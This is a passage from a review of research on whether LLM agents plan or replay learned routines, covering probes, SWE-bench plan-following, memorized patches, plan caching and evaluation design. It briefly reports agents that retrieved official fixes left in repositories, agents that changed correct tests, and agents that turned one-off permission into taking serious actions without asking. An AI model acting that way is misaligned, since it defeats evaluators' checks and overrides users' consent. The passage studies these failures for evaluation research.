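The researchers trained a probe to predict how far the agent would be from the goal after each possible move, given the part of the map it had seen. In 34% to 58% of situations, depending on the model, the probe picked the best move while the agent chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%. In a simulated online shop, the probe was right and the agent wrong in 40% to 44% of situations.

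Luo and colleagues conclude that the agents represent how good their options are but don't reliably act on this information. That would resemble Leela's failure to play moves it had found. The grid probe did well even where the best route was a detour, so it was not simply picking the move that pointed towards the goal. However, it had trained on 1,200 maps with the correct distances, and it may have learned to work out part of the answer from the agent's record of the map. Steering along the direction the probe had learned also had only limited and inconsistent effects on the agents' choices.

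Steering worked better when the researchers based it on how activations changed when an action's value changed, for instance when a square was blocked instead of free. Using the probe to choose when to intervene, they raised Qwen2.5-32B's average reward in the shop from 0.358 to 0.452 out of 1. Information about the value of actions can therefore influence these agents, even if the probe does not show exactly what information they normally use.

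Decisions about tools show a similar gap. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that a simple probe could predict whether a task required a tool, even when the agent failed to act accordingly. Starting the agent's reply to match the probe's prediction gave a better balance between accuracy and the number of tool calls than asking the agent to reason first.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) examines whether reasoning models encode the decision to call a tool before they write out their reasoning. The researchers suppressed or injected the internal signal for this decision and looked at how the reasoning changed. If the decision comes first, the written reasoning may only justify it, and an action chosen out of habit could come with an explanation that looks like a plan.

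## What the records of coding agents show

Few people can inspect a model's activations, but anyone who runs an agent can record its trajectories. Coding agents are convenient to study this way because they act through typed commands and tests can check the results. These records can contain two kinds of replay: a routine the agent follows whatever the task, and a fix it remembers from training.

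Most of the studies use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks based on real issues (mostly bug reports) from popular open-source Python projects. The agent gets the issue and the project's code as it was before the fix, and hidden tests check its patch. The developers' fix, called the reference patch, is public, so a model may have seen it in training.

### Scoring an agent against its plan

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 21,120 trajectories from SWE-agent, a widely used harness for fixing bugs. They ran it with GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a coding model from Mistral. These models came out between late 2024 and the end of 2025, so the results describe agents well behind current ones.

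SWE-agent's standard prompt includes a four-phase plan much like the template in the online-shop example. A program turns each trajectory into a string of letters, one for each action:

| Letter | Phase | Actions that count |
|---|---|---|
| N | Navigate | Listing folders, searching and reading files |
| R | Reproduce | Writing or running new tests before any edit to the application |
| P | Patch | Editing the application's code |
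| V | Validate | Writing or running new tests after an edit |

This plan does not include running the project's existing tests or checking which packages the computer has. Two of the researchers labeled 320 actions by hand, and their labels matched the program's almost perfectly.

The researchers then compare the letters with a plan of m phases in three ways:

- Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that occur at least once.
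- Order is the largest number of phases whose first occurrences follow the planned order, divided by m.
- Fidelity is m divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the trajectory combined, so it falls when the agent does something outside the plan.

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

In one of the paper's examples, the agent reads code for three steps (N N N), edits it once (P) and submits a patch that does not fix the bug. Two of the four phases occur, in the right order, so coverage and order are both 0.5. Nothing falls outside the plan, so fidelity is 1. Compliance is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

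Suppose an agent in the online shop realizes that reproducing the bug would charge a real card. It skips the reproduction phase, patches the code and validates the patch without charging anyone. Coverage and order are both 0.75, so it scores 0.83. An agent that charges the card and completes all four phases scores 1. Compliance measures whether an agent followed the instructions in its prompt, and a planner will sometimes have good reason not to follow them. So Liu and colleagues recommend using the score to monitor agents, not as a target to maximize.

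### Eight versions of the plan

The researchers ran 497 of the 500 tasks with the standard plan and seven alternatives:

| Plan in the prompt | Effect on the number of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | Lower for all four models, especially DeepSeek-R1 |
| No reproduction phase | Lower for all four |
| No validation phase | Much lower for GPT-5 mini, slightly lower for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests run at the start and the end | Lower for DeepSeek-V3, slightly lower for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
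| Summary of changes added at the end | Little change, except for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patching before reproduction | Slightly higher for DeepSeek-V3, lower for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
| Standard plan, repeated every five steps | Higher for all four |

With no plan in the prompt, each model followed its own routine. Devstral-small mostly went through all four standard phases, with some other actions in between. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction, and the two DeepSeek models usually just read code and patched it. The two models whose routines were closest to the standard plan lost the least when it was removed.

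Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan is worse than no plan. This makes sense if agents treat the plan as a full description of the job, because an agent told to navigate, reproduce and patch may then stop without validating. The clearest case is GPT-5 mini, which normally used validation to catch bad patches and improve them, and did much worse when the plan left validation out.

DeepSeek-R1's failures are weak evidence here because they probably had more to do with a fragile output format than with what the plan contained. Without the reproduction phase in its plan, the model wrote badly formed tool calls in 349 tasks, and the harness eventually ended the runs. It did the same in 413 tasks when the only change was a summary at the end, which hardly affected the other models.

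DeepSeek-V3 did worse when the plan added an early phase for running the project's existing tests. The tests' long output seems to have led it to work on problems with the test environment instead of the bug. Running those tests is good practice, and GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often did it without being told to.

Chance accounts for some of the smaller differences. Over three runs with the same standard plan, GPT-5 mini had the same result every time on 401 tasks, while DeepSeek-R1 did so on only 287. DeepSeek-V3 went from 191 solved tasks to 196 when the plan put patching before reproduction, but this gain disappeared when the researchers counted only tasks with stable results.

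### Whether a default routine is replay

A default routine alone is not evidence of replay, since anyone who fixes a bug in unfamiliar code has to read some of it first and has good reason to test the result. The test is whether the agent changes its routine when the task gives it a reason to.

GPT-5 mini's routine changed with the difficulty of the task. It tended to go straight from reading to patching on easy tasks, where the issue often contains enough information to find the bug, and reproduced the bug more often on harder ones. This looks like planning, but a learned rule such as "reproduce the bug unless the issue says where it is" would have the same effect.

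Devstral-small was less flexible. It reproduced bugs before patching even when the prompt told it to patch first, and it still reproduced them when the plan left that phase out. Liu and colleagues interpret the models' trouble with added phases as overfitting to familiar plans, but their failure to reorder phases as a preference for a workflow that works better. Either explanation could fit Devstral-small. A task like the one in the online shop, where reproducing the bug does damage, would help decide between them.

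Some failures do look like the agent kept following a routine that had stopped helping. Without a plan, each model solved between 11 and 34 tasks that it had failed with the standard plan, although only 4 to 16 of these differences held up across repeated runs. The researchers read the trajectories and found that the models following the plan had written a faulty test to reproduce the bug, then repeatedly revised the patch to satisfy it. Without the plan, the same models skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. An agent that kept track of why it was testing might have suspected the test after several failures.

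The researchers suggest that the models may have remembered the fixes in these cases. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the models had no faulty test to mislead them. The researchers also suspect memory because Devstral-small could write correct patches without validating them, but programmers also often get small fixes right without testing them.

The link between contamination and plan-following remains a conjecture, even after the researchers' comparison with SWE-bench Pro. This newer benchmark uses projects whose licenses make them less likely to be in training data, and compliance there was 13% lower on average. But its tasks are also much harder, which alone could explain the lower compliance. The models solved so few of the 266 Python tasks that the researchers used only the 31 that at least one model had solved. On these tasks, the DeepSeek models spent most of their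 effort reading and patching, without reaching validation.

### Plans that agents write themselves

The plans discussed so far came from the prompt. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had agents write their own plans and then checked whether the agents followed them. The researchers tested three fairly recent open models on SWE-bench Verified, two sets of web tasks and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores.

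The model first chose one of four kinds of plan: a fixed sequence, a sequence to revise after each step, a hierarchy of subtasks, or several candidate plans to try. It then wrote the plan and worked through the task in an ordinary ReAct loop, with the plan in its context. A program counted the plan as followed if all the steps it could match to actions occurred in the declared order, even with other actions in between.

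In a further condition, the harness itself enforced the plan. For a hierarchy, for example, it gave each subtask in turn to a separate worker. On SWE-bench Verified, this kind of enforced plan worked best for all three models:

| Model | Kept the declared order | Solved, no written plan | Solved, written plan | Solved, enforced hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25.4% | 38.4% | 36.0% | 44.2% |
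| Qwen3.6-35B | 23.5% | 17.9% | 22.3% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.1% | 12.7% | 12.6% | 29.0% |

The agents kept to their plans in at most about a quarter of these runs, and only Qwen3.6-35B solved noticeably more tasks after writing a plan. On the other benchmarks, the share of plans that agents kept to ranged from 21.5% to 67.9%. The enforced hierarchy helped much more, but dividing the work among workers may have contributed as much as keeping the steps in order.

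Agents were less likely to keep to longer plans. With Qwen3.6-35B on SWE-bench Verified, they kept to 47.9% of plans with fewer than four steps and 5.9% of plans with eight to ten. This could happen even if the agent doesn't lose track of its plan over time. An agent with a constant 80% chance of carrying out each step in order would keep to about half of its three-step plans and a tenth of its ten-step plans.

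It is also hard to judge whether an agent followed a plan at all. Two people who checked 100 of the household runs agreed only weakly, scoring 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### Why a written plan is weak evidence of planning

A plan such as "reproduce the bug, patch it, run the tests" suits almost any issue, so it may itself be a replayed template.

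An agent that drops its plan may be planning well. Suppose it intends to search four files and finds the bug in the first. It has no reason to open the other three, but the program would count the plan as broken. An agent can also plan badly by following a careful plan exactly, even after an early result has shown that it won't work.

Readers also cannot rely on how sensible a plan looks. Oota and colleagues had a language model grade the plans in the household tasks, and the grades had almost no relation to success (correlations between −0.06 and 0.18). DeepSeek-V4-Flash got higher grades for its step-by-step plans than for its sets of candidate plans, but it solved 64% of tasks with step-by-step plans and 91% with candidate sets, which also gave it several attempts.

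The models matched the four kinds of plan to individual tasks no better than a random reshuffling of the same choices would have. Even the way a model chooses how to plan may therefore be a habit. But choosing well would probably have helped little, because retrying the best single kind of plan worked about as well as making the ideal choice for every task.

Written plans are better evidence of planning when they include details specific to the task. As with GPT-6 Astra's game notes, researchers could change one of these details, such as a file name, and see whether the agent's actions change to match.

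### How long a plan affects the agent

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, looked for the influence of a written plan inside the network. They ran Meta's Llama-3.1-70B on 80 household tasks and asked it early in each one for a step-by-step plan, which then stayed in its context. Afterwards, they fed the model the same record with and without the request and the plan, and compared its activations just before each action:

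difference = 1 − cos(h_with, h_without)

Here h_with and h_without are the activations in the two versions, and the cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction. The average difference was 0.453 before the first action after the plan and 0.110 before the second, about a quarter as large. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.382 to 0.068.

The researchers acknowledge that their measurement doesn't establish the title's suggestion that the agent soon stops using its plan. Besides the plan, the two records differ in length and in the position of every later word. The researchers did not test an unrelated exchange of the same length, such as a request for a poem, which might have caused a similar jump in the first difference. The difference may also have declined later because, once the agent has acted, both records contain its thoughts and actions, which may repeat parts of the plan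 even in the record meant to exclude it.

The pattern also varies between models. In a small test of Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, the difference grew over time instead of shrinking.

In a separate experiment, Mehta and Datta shortened the agent's context to see which parts it needed. Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in 56.7% of runs with its full history and in 22.0% when the harness kept only the instructions and the four latest messages. Keeping the plan as well did not help, with a success rate of 20.7%. The agent seems to have needed its earlier observations, such as where it had already looked, more than the plan.

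These were short chores, and plans may matter more in longer coding tasks. Liu and colleagues found that repeating the standard plan every five steps helped all four models. But only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely, so the reminders may have helped mainly by refocusing the agents on the bug.

### Staying with the first explanation

A record can also show whether an agent changes its mind. *DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 120 past failures from distributed systems, which are programs that run across many computers. The agents had to identify the code that caused each failure without fixing it.

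In one failure of ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates other programs, the bug report emphasized the part of the system that reaches agreement between servers. Agents often went straight to that part's folder and searched only there. The cause was one folder higher, so they missed it and settled on a coherent but wrong explanation.

The researchers call this tunnel vision. Of the 124 runs they could analyze, only 26 ended with the agent blaming code outside the first two files it had opened. Staying with those files isn't always a mistake, because an agent that opens the right file first has nothing to revise. Of the 80 successful runs, 9 ended outside the first two files, compared with 17 of the 44 unsuccessful ones. Most of the unsuccessful agents stayed with their first files, but the others looked further and still failed.

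These agents may have been planning from a mistaken belief, like the models that mistook new games for old ones. Even accurate information can mislead an agent. In *DDBench*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents extra logs and notes for 31 hard bugs in distributed systems. This raised their average success rate from 31% to 50%, but in some cases a true observation made far from the fault led even a strong model to work on the wrong layer of the system.

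Newer models still depend on such clues, but less. GPT-6 Astra found 94.8% of the faulty code when the report named the faulty function and had no error trace, and 65.6% when the report named no relevant code.

### Fixes that models remember

If a model has memorized the reference patch, the rest of its trajectory is little evidence of whether it planned, because it may open a few files and run a test before writing a patch it could have produced without them.

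Researchers can look for such memories by hiding the repository and asking a model which file contains the bug. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% for projects outside it. The 53% shows how often a model can guess the file, since issues often mention a class or an error message that points to it. Only the 23-point gap suggests special familiarity, which might be with the project rather than the particular fix.

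Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a more detailed test in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. Experts divided each issue into pieces and revealed them to a model round by round, from the most general to the most specific. The prompts included the task's identification number but no code. After each round, the experts checked whether the model's answer contained correct details that they had not yet revealed. Every model tested gave such details on more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and produced parts of the actual patch or the hidden tests on more than 18%.

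The 65% includes tasks where the model named only the right file or function, which it may have guessed. Exact lines of a patch are much harder to guess, so the 18% is stronger evidence of memory. Running the same test on issues written after the models' training would show how often guessing succeeds.

Song tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 remembered solutions by having it solve nine of the tasks five times each, in separate sessions. It was given only the issue each time. On two tasks from Django, a framework for building websites, it wrote the same patch all five times without reasoning first. One patch was identical to the reference patch and the other was nearly identical. Both fitted the project's code, which the model had not been shown.

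Identical answers alone would be weak evidence, because Song used the setting that makes a model's output as repeatable as possible, and a simple bug may have one obvious fix. The match with unseen code is stronger evidence. In another task, the model reasoned at length and wrote five different patches, all of which also fitted the code. Song counts this as genuine reasoning, but the model may have combined memory and planning by remembering the file and working out the change.

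### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) note in *SWE Atlas* that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because of contamination. They add that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it screened the benchmark for signs of memorization and left out the tasks it flagged.

Faulty tests were another problem. According to Song, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed and blamed 59.4% of the failures on the tests. Some tests required a particular way of writing the fix, and others checked for behavior that the issue didn't mention.

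Faulty tests and contamination make each other worse. An agent cannot plan for a requirement it has no way to discover, so it may write a good patch and still fail the tests. A model that has memorized the reference patch can meet the requirement without identifying it, so a higher score at the top of the ranking may reflect better recall of reference patches.

SWE-bench Verified also no longer distinguished strong models clearly. Yan and colleagues compared six models that scored within 7 percentage points of each other on it. On their 31 hardest distributed-system bugs, the same models were up to 42 points apart. Memorized fixes could explain the close scores on the older benchmark, but so could the fact that most of its tasks had become easy.

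### Familiar code in disguise

Chen and colleagues also disguised the repositories, much as other researchers had disguised Blocksworld. They reworded the issues and renamed files, classes and functions. For example, Django's "QuerySet" could become "LedgerSuite". They also reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the bug without changing how they behaved. The bug and the hidden tests stayed the same.

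| Model | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Most of the drop came from the new names, which alone lowered the scores of the first three models by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the issue made little or no difference. In the two models whose actions the researchers categorized, more than 80% of the additional actions explored the code. In one Django task, the agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, but submitted the same patch both times.

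In that example, the agent seems to have remembered where Django keeps its code rather than the fix itself, and it had to search again when the names changed. A developer who has used Django for years has the same advantage, and it helps with planning. But it also means that a score on Django tasks will overestimate how quickly the agent works in a company's private code.

The strange names may have made the tasks harder, as they can in Blocksworld. To check, the researchers disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4 mini. The model solved 19 tasks (17.3%) with the disguise and 19 without, so the disguise did not seem to add difficulty. But the sample was small. On the older benchmark, the disguise had reduced the model's successes by about a quarter. The same reduction here would have been only four or five tasks, and chance could have hidden a difference that small.

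### Checks that found little memorization

Other benchmarks show fewer signs of recall, even when their tasks come from public code. Jiang and colleagues took 66 failure reports that did not name the exact file or function at fault and tested how much GPT-5.4 could find without seeing the code:

| What GPT-5.4 received | Faulty files found | Faulty functions found |
|---|---|---|
| Issue number and project name only | 0% | 0% |
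| Report without the issue number | 42.7% | 21.1% |
| Report with the issue number | 43.9% | 17.1% |
| Report and access to the code | 76.0% | 46.7% |

The issue numbers made no clear difference, though they should have helped the model if it had memorized these issues. Access to the code more than doubled the share of faulty functions it found. The model also named 43% of files from the report alone, which shows how easily a good guess can be mistaken for memory.

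Older failures have had more time to get into training data, so a model that relied on memory should do better on them. The researchers compared 13 models in the same harness, and none did meaningfully better on older failures. The correlations between a failure's age and the model's score ranged from −0.11 to 0.06, and were close to zero for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers note that this does not rule out all memorization.

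Raghavendra and colleagues compared successful patches with the reference patches in their own benchmark. They divided the number of added lines that appeared in both patches by the number that appeared in either. For tasks that reorganize existing code, the average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. For tasks that involve writing new tests, the average was between 0.08 and 0.11 for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. They found no clear evidence of memorization, since copied patches would score close to 1.

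For two equally long patches, 0.51 means that they share about two thirds of their lines, rather than half. Much of this overlap may be unavoidable, because most of these tasks specify the new code's interface. But the average can include a few exact copies, and a model that remembers how a fix works can implement it with different code.

An agent can also find the answer during the task without remembering or planning anything. In early runs by Jiang and colleagues, the repositories still contained changes made after the failure, including the official fix, and the folder names included the issue number. The researchers saw agents search for and retrieve the fix. A scan for the issue number, which the agents were not supposed to see, flagged 102 of GPT-5.4's 360 attempts. After the researchers removed the later changes and renamed the folders, the scan flagged four.

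## Systems built to reuse plans

A coding agent's record rarely shows whether the agent worked out a step or repeated a routine from training. This is clearer in systems designed to store plans and replay them, usually to save time or money. Their developers know which steps came from storage, so they can measure what replay saves, find where it fails, and check whether an outsider would have noticed the replay.

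### Stored plans in classical planning

Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, extended STRIPS, a program that planned for a mobile robot, so that it could reuse its plans. After finding a plan, the new version replaced the particular rooms, doors and boxes with variables. It stored the result as a macro-operator, a plan template that also recorded what had to be true before each step. The planner could later use the whole sequence as if it were a single action.

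The researchers tested this on five problems, letting STRIPS reuse plans from earlier ones. Macro-operators cut the time to solve the fourth problem from about 14 minutes to under 5, but the third took almost as long as it had without them. STRIPS could solve the fifth, which needed eleven actions, only with macro-operators. The researchers had designed the series to show what stored plans could do, so the results are weak evidence of how much time such plans typically save.

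A second program, PLANEX, carried out the plans. Before each action, it looked for the latest point in the plan from which the remaining steps would still reach the goal. It could therefore skip steps that had become unnecessary and repeat steps that had failed. In one run, when a box blocked the door to the robot's destination, PLANEX filled in the plan's variables differently to send the robot through another room. If no part of the plan applied any more, STRIPS made a new plan.

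In case-based planning, which Kristian Hammond and others developed in the 1980s, a planner normally works by finding a similar old problem and adapting its solution. In *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, Nebel and Koehler (1995) proved that adapting an old plan is, in the worst case, no easier than planning from scratch, even if the new goal differs from the old one by a single fact. If adapting a plan to one more fact were always easy, a planner could start with an empty plan and an empty goal, add the facts of the real goal one at a time, and adapt the plan after each. It would then solve any task in a modest number of easy steps, which is impossible if planning is hard.

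Adapting a plan can be harder than making a new one. For some tasks that a planner can solve quickly from scratch, adapting an old plan while keeping as many of its steps as possible is NP-hard. This result applies only to planners with that requirement. Later planners that could drop old steps often saved time.

The planner also has to match old objects to new ones. Nebel and Koehler show that finding the best match is NP-hard even in Blocksworld, where finding some valid plan is easy. In their tests with eight blocks, adapting an old plan sometimes took more than five times as long as planning from scratch. A second system saved time on e-mail tasks but never in Blocksworld. The e-mail tasks left far fewer matches to consider because a message can't stand in for a mailbox, while any block can stand in for any other.

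### Agentic Plan Caching

With language models, the costs are the other way round, because planning with a large model is expensive and looking up an old plan costs almost nothing. Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Plan Caching*, built a system around this difference. In their main set-up, a planner model decides what information to ask for, and a second, smaller model looks it up in the documents. The system handles each request as follows:

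1. A small model reduces the request to a keyword for the kind of task, without names or numbers.
2. The system looks for a plan template stored under exactly that keyword.
3. If there is one, a small planner model fills in the details and directs the rest of the task.
4. If there is none, a large planner model plans the task in the usual way.
5. When the large model succeeds, the system strips its record of long reasoning, names and numbers, and stores what remains as a new template.

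For example, one request was for Costco's working capital ratio in 2019. The large model obtained the company's current assets ($23,485 million) and current liabilities ($23,237 million), then divided the first by the second to get 1.01. The template kept these two steps. When a later request was for Best Buy's ratio in 2021, the small model filled in the new company and year and correctly followed the template to get 1.19.

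The table gives accuracy and total cost on each set of tasks:

| Tasks | Large planner only | Small planner only | Plan caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench (company accounts) | 91.0%, $4.03 | 54.0%, $0.21 | 85.5%, $1.86 |
| TabMWP (math problems with tables) | 83.0%, $3.35 | 55.5%, $0.19 | 82.0%, $2.03 |
| QASPER (questions about research papers) | 58.0%, $2.14 | 53.0%, $0.21 | 57.0%, $0.78 |
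| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 64.5%, $1.14 | 48.4%, $0.65 | 61.3%, $0.85 |
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 61.3%, $1.34 | 48.4%, $0.60 | 58.1%, $0.81 |
| GAIA (multi-step tasks with tools) | 37.6%, $69.02 | 19.4%, $3.16 | 37.0%, $16.27 |

On average, plan caching cut costs by 50.31% and kept 96.61% of the large planner's accuracy. It also cut the time taken by 27.28%, but that figure comes from only 100 FinanceBench questions, 46 of which used a stored plan. Accuracy fell most on FinanceBench, by 5.5 percentage points, or 11 of its 200 questions.

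The system was about as accurate when it used a stored plan as when the large model planned from scratch. The repeated tasks may have been easier, but someone who saw only the answers could not have told which method produced them. The small model's messages would not have helped either. In the Best Buy example, its message gave a sensible reason for requesting the two totals, "so I can calculate the working capital ratio", but that reason came from the template.

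Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent wrong matches by comparing keywords instead of whole requests. Two requests can look similar because they mention the same company, even if they need different plans. The researchers also required the keywords to be identical. When they relaxed this rule on FinanceBench, the system reused more plans and made more mistakes:

| Similarity required between keywords | Requests that used a stored plan | Accuracy | Cost |
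|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 46% | 85.5% | $1.86 |
| Over 80% | 54% | 83.0% | $1.15 |
| Over 60% | 64% | 77.0% | $0.93 |

Two requests can share a keyword but need different plans. The large model takes over when no keyword matches, but not when a matching plan is wrong. Suppose the next request defines the working capital ratio differently, leaving unsold stock out of the assets. That request could easily get the same keyword, and the small model would then follow the template and divide the wrong totals unless it accounted for the new definition.

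### Replaying clicks and taps

A stored click is more fragile than a stored question, because the button may have moved or a pop-up may cover it. Bai, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Reuse, Rewrite, or Reject*, list six kinds of change that can break a stored routine in a phone app. Here they are with examples from an app for ordering tea:

| What changed | Example | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
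| State of the app | The tea is already in the cart | Avoids adding it again |
| Layout or workflow | A button has moved, or checkout works differently | Finds the moved button, but leaves a new workflow to the model |
| Interruption | A pop-up covers the screen | Deals with it if it is known to be harmless, otherwise calls the model |
| Requested value | Two teas instead of one | Puts in the new number |
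| Requested object | A different drink | Looks for it on the current screen |
| Wording | The same order in other words | Uses the same routine if the meaning is clear |

For every step, the system stores what the screen showed before and after. Before it repeats a step, it checks that the step fits the current request and screen. It then performs the step once and checks for the expected result. Suppose a user who previously ordered one jasmine tea now asks for two. The system can reuse the steps that lead to the order page, but it must set the quantity to 2 and confirm that the screen shows 2. If a check fails, the model that normally runs the agent takes over, and replay can resume later.

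Bai and colleagues tested three of the six kinds of change on real phones, with agents built on five small models. The ranges show the lowest and highest success rates among the five:

| Change | Replay only | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| State of the app | 49–60% | 93–98% |
| Requested value | 44–54% | 93–98% |
| Wording | 49–57% | 92–97% |

The full system can also insert new values, recognise reworded requests and call the model, so the checks alone do not explain the gain. The paper also reports overall success rates of 41% to 59% for these tests, but they come from multiplying the two columns and are hard to interpret.

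Stored steps made up 71% to 80% of the actions on these phones, and tasks ran 1.8 to 3.9 times as fast as with the model alone. On AndroidWorld, a standard set of phone tasks, the system used 78% to 90% fewer tokens but ran only 1.2 to 1.9 times as fast, partly because reading the screen before and after each action was slow. These figures leave out the work of recording the routines.

*EchoPath* (Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar system for desktop computers. The system stores a small picture of everything it clicks and looks for that picture on the current screen. If it can't find a button but the routine otherwise still fits, the model only has to locate the button. If the routine no longer fits, the model plans again.

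The researchers recorded 159 tasks and then repeated them at a different screen resolution, so clicking at the old coordinates would often have missed. They compared EchoPath with Synapse, which shows the model a record of the earlier run and lets it plan each step. Both used GPT-5.5:

| Method | Tasks completed | Median tokens | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoPath | 91.2% | 20,370 | 127.5 seconds |
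| Synapse | 91.8% | 586,386 | 315.7 seconds |

The token counts show which system was replaying, but the success rates again do not. The first runs had used a median of about 572,000 tokens, so showing the model an old run did not reduce the number of tokens it used to plan. Token counts would be a less reliable sign of routines a model learned in training, because the model may still write out reasoning for each step.

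EchoPath's check of the starting screen was less reliable than these results suggest. In a separate test, it accepted 49 of 50 suitable screens but also 11 of 50 unsuitable ones, most of them from a different application. Zhao and colleagues say that rearranged toolbars, translated menus and nearly identical buttons can still make the system fail.

In both systems, the stored before-and-after states act as a small part of a transition model. The systems can use them to detect that an old plan has stopped working, but not to judge whether a step is still a good idea. In the online shop, an agent replaying a stored routine to reproduce the bug would find the payment button in its usual place and then the expected double charge. Both checks would pass even if the test system had begun to charge real cards. Bai and colleagues' system leaves payment dialogs to the model, but developers can add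 such exceptions only for dangers they have thought of.

### Lessons applied in the wrong place

Many agents also reuse plans more loosely, by keeping written notes from one session to the next. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents complete harmless tasks, then gave them new tasks to which the earlier lesson did not apply. In one experiment, a user who was tidying up files told the agent that it did not need to keep asking for confirmation. Agents with notes from such sessions later took much more serious actions, in simulations, without asking first. Two of the models almost never did this without notes. In another experiment, agents that had correctly updated outdated software tests later changed tests that were correct.

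Part of the problem arose when the agents wrote notes that turned permission for one occasion into a general rule. In an audit of 599 notes, 93% were broader than what the user had said. But agents also overextended the lesson, though usually less often, when they had the full transcript of the earlier session instead of a note, so more careful notes would only partly help.

Any system that turns one run into a reusable plan faces a version of this problem, because it has to remove details of the original task, and some of those details may be conditions the plan depends on. It can remove Costco's name, for example, but it has to keep the condition that the files are disposable. When STRIPS replaced names with variables, it worked out again what had to be true before each step, but a one-line note usually doesn't include such conditions.

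Like the agent that fetched a useless key, these agents may have been planning from a false belief, in this case about what the user wanted, rather than replaying a learned plan. Liang and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out such mistakes and tested mostly Claude models, so the results don't show how often agents make them in ordinary use.

### When reuse is the better choice

Reuse makes most sense when the same kind of task recurs and its surroundings change little. An office that exports the same report every week probably gains more from a stored routine with checks than from having a model plan the export each time, even if the model always plans well. The routine costs less to run, and someone can inspect it in advance.

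The savings take time to build up. In Zhang and colleagues' FinanceBench test, only 14% of requests had matched a stored plan after the first fifth of the questions, compared with 48% by the end. But even if no request matches, keywords and templates add only about 1.3% to the bill, and the system can switch caching off if matches remain rare. A large collection of plans brings its own problems, and Fikes and colleagues already warned that a planner that never discards old plans could be overwhelmed by them.

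The case for reuse is weaker when a wrong step is hard to undo. A system can easily repeat a failed search, but it may not be able to reverse a payment or restore a deleted file. Developers can still replay a plan to reach the payment page and have a capable model decide each time whether to pay.

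## Designing an evaluation that predicts reliability

Developers can decide how much to leave to learned routines only if they know how often their tasks will change. Suppose a company is choosing between two agents, with invented success rates. One replays learned plans and solves 98% of familiar tasks but only 20% of unfamiliar ones. The other plans each time and solves 88% of both. If a share u of the company's tasks is unfamiliar, the replaying agent's overall success rate is

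0.98 × (1 − u) + 0.20 × u = 0.98 − 0.78u.

| Unfamiliar tasks | Replaying agent | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 88% |
| 5% | 94.1% | 88% |
| 12.8% | 88% | 88% |
| 30% | 74.6% | 88% |

The planning agent does better overall once u, the share of unfamiliar tasks, exceeds 0.10/0.78, or about 12.8%. A benchmark of only familiar tasks would put the replaying agent ten points ahead, so a company with 30% unfamiliar tasks would choose the wrong agent if it relied on that benchmark.

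The mix can also shift after the company has chosen an agent. If an online shop changes its payment provider and the unfamiliar share rises from 5% to 30%, the replaying agent's failure rate rises from 5.9% to 25.4%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

### What a success rate leaves out

Users may care only about how often an agent succeeds, not how it chooses its actions. If 5% of the tasks are unfamiliar, the company should choose the replaying agent, and it has no reason to pay for planning itself. But an agent's success rate on a test predicts its success only on similar tasks.

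In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drew a related distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as performance on the wider population of similar questions. Neither measures performance on a different kind of question. Adding familiar tasks to a test makes the estimate for familiar tasks more precise, but it provides no information about unfamiliar ones.

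A score of 94.1% could come from the replaying agent on a test with 5% unfamiliar tasks, or from an agent that solves 94.1% of both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. If the unfamiliar share rose to 30%, the two agents' scores would differ by almost 20 points. Reporting success rates separately for familiar and unfamiliar tasks lets each user calculate the overall rate for their own mix.

### Writing matched pairs

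To measure the two rates fairly, evaluators can write tasks in pairs that differ in one goal, rule or cue. Here are three invented pairs for an agent that handles customer requests:

| What differs | Familiar version | Changed version | What a replaying agent might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Cancel the whole order | Cancel only the items that have not shipped | Cancel everything |
| Rule | The agent may issue any refund | Refunds over $100 need a manager's approval first | Issue a $150 refund at once |
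| Cue | An address change under the subject "Address change" | The same request under the subject "Refund" | Start a refund |

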